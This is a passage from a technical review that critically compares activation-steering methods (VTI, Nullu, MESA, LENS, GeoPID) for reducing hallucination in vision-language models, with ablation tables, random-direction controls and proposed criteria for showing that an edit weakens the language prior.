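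Nullu did worse than VTI in the MESA paper's version of this test. Accuracy rose to 78.7%, and the model answered "yes" for 83% of the present objects and 26% of the absent ones. These rates give a $d'$ of about 1.6, the same as for the unedited model, so Nullu made the model more cautious about answering "yes" but no better at telling present objects from absent ones.

A third team, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), found in *GEOPID* that VTI lowered accuracy by 1.04 points on a broader set of multiple-choice questions. VTI corrected 9.2% of the wrong answers but made 4.6% of the right ones wrong. About 74% of the answers had been right to begin with, so for every 100 questions it corrected roughly 2.4 answers and made 3.4 wrong. Together with the loss on MM-Vet, this suggests that VTI's vector affects much more than hallucinated objects.

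### MESA: inducing hallucination on purpose

MESA tries to avoid these side effects by changing how the contrast is made. It learns a small disturbance of the image tokens that makes the model more likely to hallucinate but changes its other predictions as little as possible, and then steers in the opposite direction. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on each original image and on degraded versions of it (noisy, masked, blurred or cut up and shuffled), and also without any image. Store the probabilities for the first word of each answer.
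2. Train a two-layer network that adds a bounded disturbance to the image tokens. The training pulls the model's predictions towards the stored predictions for the degraded inputs, and holds the less likely words near their original probabilities.
3. Subtract the hidden states with the disturbance from those without it, and take the first principal direction of the differences at each layer.
4. Add that direction to the states of generated tokens at every layer.

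With $P$ for the disturbed predictions, $P_k$ for those from degraded input $k$ and $P_0$ for the originals, the training minimises

$$\sum_k w_k\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, P_k) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, P_0)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. The weights $w_k$ favour the degraded inputs that change the predictions most. The first term covers the 50 likeliest tokens. The second leaves out the top five, so that the disturbance is free to change the answer itself.

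This contrast is closer to the language prior than one between true and false captions, because its targets are the model's predictions when it has little or no visual input. However, the constraint on side effects is fairly weak, because the top five tokens carry about 84.5% of the probability and the top 50 about 96%, which leaves only about 12% for the second term to protect. The stored predictions also cover only the first word of an answer, where the end-of-text token is very unlikely, so the training doesn't directly control when a caption ends.

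MESA's results are nevertheless much better than VTI's. LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S fell about 18 points, from 48.8 to 31.0, with an average length of 93.5. Length alone would explain less than two of those points. The end-of-text margin and the word frequencies stayed close to the unedited model's. MESA controls length less well when the model samples its words at random instead of always choosing the most likely one. With five sampling methods, the captions were 9 to 10% shorter than without steering, and CHAIR_S fell by 11 to 16 points. MESA's advantage over VTI was small on AMBER, where 27.4% of its descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with 28.1% for VTI and 36.4% without steering. Its main benefit there was higher coverage (50.4%, compared with 47.6% for VTI).

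The paper's ablation casts doubt on the explanation for these gains. It trains the disturbance with each loss term separately and computes a steering direction from each result.

| Training of the disturbance | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Recall | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48.8 | 13.4 | 77.7 | 98.7 |
| Imitate the degraded inputs only | 46.4 | 12.2 | 79.3 | 104.4 |
| Preserve the original predictions only | 41.6 | 11.2 | 75.6 | 93.8 |
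| Both | 31.0 | 8.6 | 75.8 | 93.5 |

The preservation term contains no examples of hallucination, and a disturbance of zero would satisfy it perfectly. Yet the direction obtained with that term alone lowered CHAIR_S by 7.2 points, three times as much as the direction trained to induce hallucination. The combination clearly worked best, so the hallucination targets contribute something, but a disturbance that had no reason to resemble a prior produced about 40% of the full effect. A plausible explanation is that many kinds of damage to the image tokens change the hidden states in a similar way, and that steering away from this change helps. The paper does not test a random vector of matched length for comparison. In the tests of MAST, such a vector did better on LLaVA-1.5 than the mean difference.

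### Edits in late layers mostly change words

The layer where an edit is applied also affects what it can change. In early layers, changing the image tokens can still influence how the model interprets the image. By the last layers, the model has already combined the image with the question, so an edit there may do little more than make some output words more likely than others.

Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026), in *Through the LENS*, tested steering at different depths in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B. They divided the hidden states at each layer into 8,192 local neighbourhoods, each a cloud of similar states around a centre with ten main directions of variation. To steer towards a concept such as polar bears, they moved each state part of the way to the centre $\mu_k$ of the matching neighbourhood:

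$$h_{\mathrm{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,\mu_k$$

They could edit the image tokens, the text tokens or both. A language model then graded the output for fluency and for how well it expressed the concept. The final score was the harmonic mean of the two grades, on a scale from 0 to 2.

At layer 8 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5, editing only the image tokens worked well. The median score was 1.31 when the concept came from a neighbourhood dominated by image tokens and 1.24 when it came from one dominated by text tokens. Near the end of either network, such edits largely failed. Kachko and colleagues suggest that the visual information has by then moved into the rest of the sequence, so editing the image tokens comes too late.

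When the concept came from text, adding a mean-difference vector in these late layers often worked better than moving towards a neighbourhood's centre. Kachko and colleagues suspect that the added vector simply forces a change of vocabulary. If so, this would help explain the behaviour of REVIS, which edits LLaVA's next-to-last layer, and of Nullu, which gets most of its benefit from the last two layers. Such edits can make the model less likely to mention an object that isn't in the picture without changing what it took from the picture.

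The link to hallucination is indirect, however. The image in these experiments was plain grey, so a successful edit made the model describe something that was not in it. The experiments measure control over the output, which does not necessarily mean better use of the image. For visual concepts, the comparison between methods also favours the neighbourhoods, because they came from images and captions while the mean-difference vectors came from sentences.

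### GeoPID: amplifying what only the image contributes

Instead of removing a suspected prior, one can strengthen the image tokens along directions that the text does not use. In October 2026, Kim and colleagues tried this with GeoPID and included several of the controls missing from earlier work. They find the directions without using correct answers:

1. Take the image tokens and text tokens of a batch of examples at one layer, and find the top 64 principal directions of each group.
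2. Project the text directions out of the image tokens.
3. Take the top 32 principal directions of what remains as the columns of a matrix $G$.

For a new question, the method changes every image token's state at that layer to

$$h_{\mathrm{new}} = h + \alpha\, G G^{\top} h$$

This multiplies the component within the vision-only subspace by $1+\alpha$ and leaves everything perpendicular to that subspace unchanged, including the component along the 64 text directions. For example, with $G = (1, 0)^{\top}$ and $\alpha = 2$, the state $(1, 4)$ becomes $(3, 4)$.

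To check whether the choice of subspace matters, Kim and colleagues amplified other directions at the same layer depth and strength ($\alpha = 1$) on 15 combinations of model and benchmark:

| Amplified directions | Number | Change in accuracy (points) | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-only | 32 | +0.47 | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Text-only | 7 | −0.47 | 4.5% | 3.2% |
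| Shared by image and text | not given | −1.67 | 4.1% | 4.9% |
| Random | 32 | +0.07 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Random, perpendicular to the text directions | 32 | +0.07 | 0.6% | 0.2% |

The ordering matches the method's prediction, but the differences are small and reported without confidence intervals. The random control is also weaker than it looks. In a model with 4,096 hidden dimensions, 32 random directions account for an average of 32/4,096, or 0.8%, of a state's squared length. Principal directions account for far more by design, so doubling the component along them moves the state much further. That alone could explain why the random edits changed so few answers. If the vision-only subspace accounted for 20% of the squared length, the random edit would need five times the strength to move the state as far. The text-only and shared directions are a better comparison, since amplifying them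 changed many answers but did more harm than good.

The main result, an average relative gain of 7.63% over 22 models and 14 benchmarks, depends heavily on three models from the ViGoRL family. This is clearest when Kim and colleagues set the layer and strength by a fixed rule instead of tuning them on 100 labelled questions per benchmark. The three ViGoRL models then gained between 22 and 45 points on average, while the other 19 models gained about 0.8 points.

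Among the models in which text directions dominated, part of the accuracy gain came from reducing overuse of a single answer option, which raises accuracy regardless of what the picture contains. The most frequently chosen option received 72% of predictions before the edit and 54% after it, while the most frequent correct option accounted for only 39% of correct answers.

Kim and colleagues separated this effect from better use of the image. They had a language model that could not see the images sort the questions by the evidence each requires. They then measured the gain in the text-dominated models with the right image, an image from another question, and a blank image.

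| Kind of question | Right image | Wrong image | Blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text is enough | +22.6 | +17.7 | +1.3 |
| Text suggests the answer | +15.3 | +7.4 | 0.0 |
| Requires looking at the image | +13.1 | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| Requires combining image and text | +13.9 | −3.3 | +0.3 |

On questions that require the image, almost all of the gain disappears when the image is replaced with an unrelated one. This is the paper's strongest evidence that the edit makes these models use the image. On questions that can be answered from the text alone, more than three quarters of the gain remains with an unrelated image, so something other than better use of the image explains most of the gain.

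Strengthening visual directions does not necessarily weaken the language prior. GeoPID's text directions describe where the text tokens lie, not which answer the model expects. Image tokens can also carry a prior, and amplifying them could strengthen it.

### What would show that an edit removed the prior

Convincing evidence would start with pictures that contradict common knowledge. After the edit, the model should answer correctly more often on these pictures and less often repeat the answer it gives without the image. It should still do as well as before on ordinary pictures, where the usual answer is right. The invented figures below show how these measurements distinguish a weaker prior from other effects.

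| Effect of the edit | Altered picture: usual answer | Altered picture: correct answer | Ordinary picture: correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 50% | 40% | 95% |
| Weaker prior | 20% | 70% | 95% |
| General disturbance | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Avoidance of the usual answer | 20% | 50% | 60% |

Agreement with the usual answer falls in all three edited cases, so a drop in that column alone can't distinguish between them. The ordinary pictures should include some blurred or dark ones, because a model can often answer correctly from a clear picture without the prior. A model that loses accuracy only on unclear pictures has probably lost an expectation that it relied on to answer correctly.

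A blind input does not capture expectations that the picture itself triggers. The model's answer to the unaltered version of the same picture is a better reference for these expectations than its blind answer.

Each result also needs a comparison with random subspaces of equal rank, preferably several, because any two subspaces could differ by luck. As the GeoPID results illustrate, equal rank is not enough if the random edit moves the states much less than the edit being tested. When a method amplifies or adds a vector, the random vector can be rescaled to match. A projection can't remove more than the whole component, so for projections it makes more sense to draw the random directions from those in which the states vary most. Captions should also be compared at equal length.

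Some existing experiments meet part of this standard. Golovanevsky and colleagues steered models on images of recoloured objects, where the prior directly conflicts with the picture. Kim and colleagues used random directions, mismatched images and questions sorted by the evidence they require. They also plotted how often models answered as if they could not see the image. In text-dominated models, this rate fell as accuracy rose.

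GeoPID's benchmarks include HallusionBench, in which some images have been edited to conflict with common knowledge. With the fixed rule, the 19 models outside the ViGoRL family gained an average of 0.35 points on it. Scores move in steps of about 0.6 points, which implies about 166 questions, so the average gain is about half a question. Tuning the layer and strength for each model raised the average gain to 1.8 points, or three questions. These scores combine altered and unaltered images, so an improvement on one kind could hide a loss on the other. CounterCount's matched pairs would make it possible to score the same method on each kind separately.
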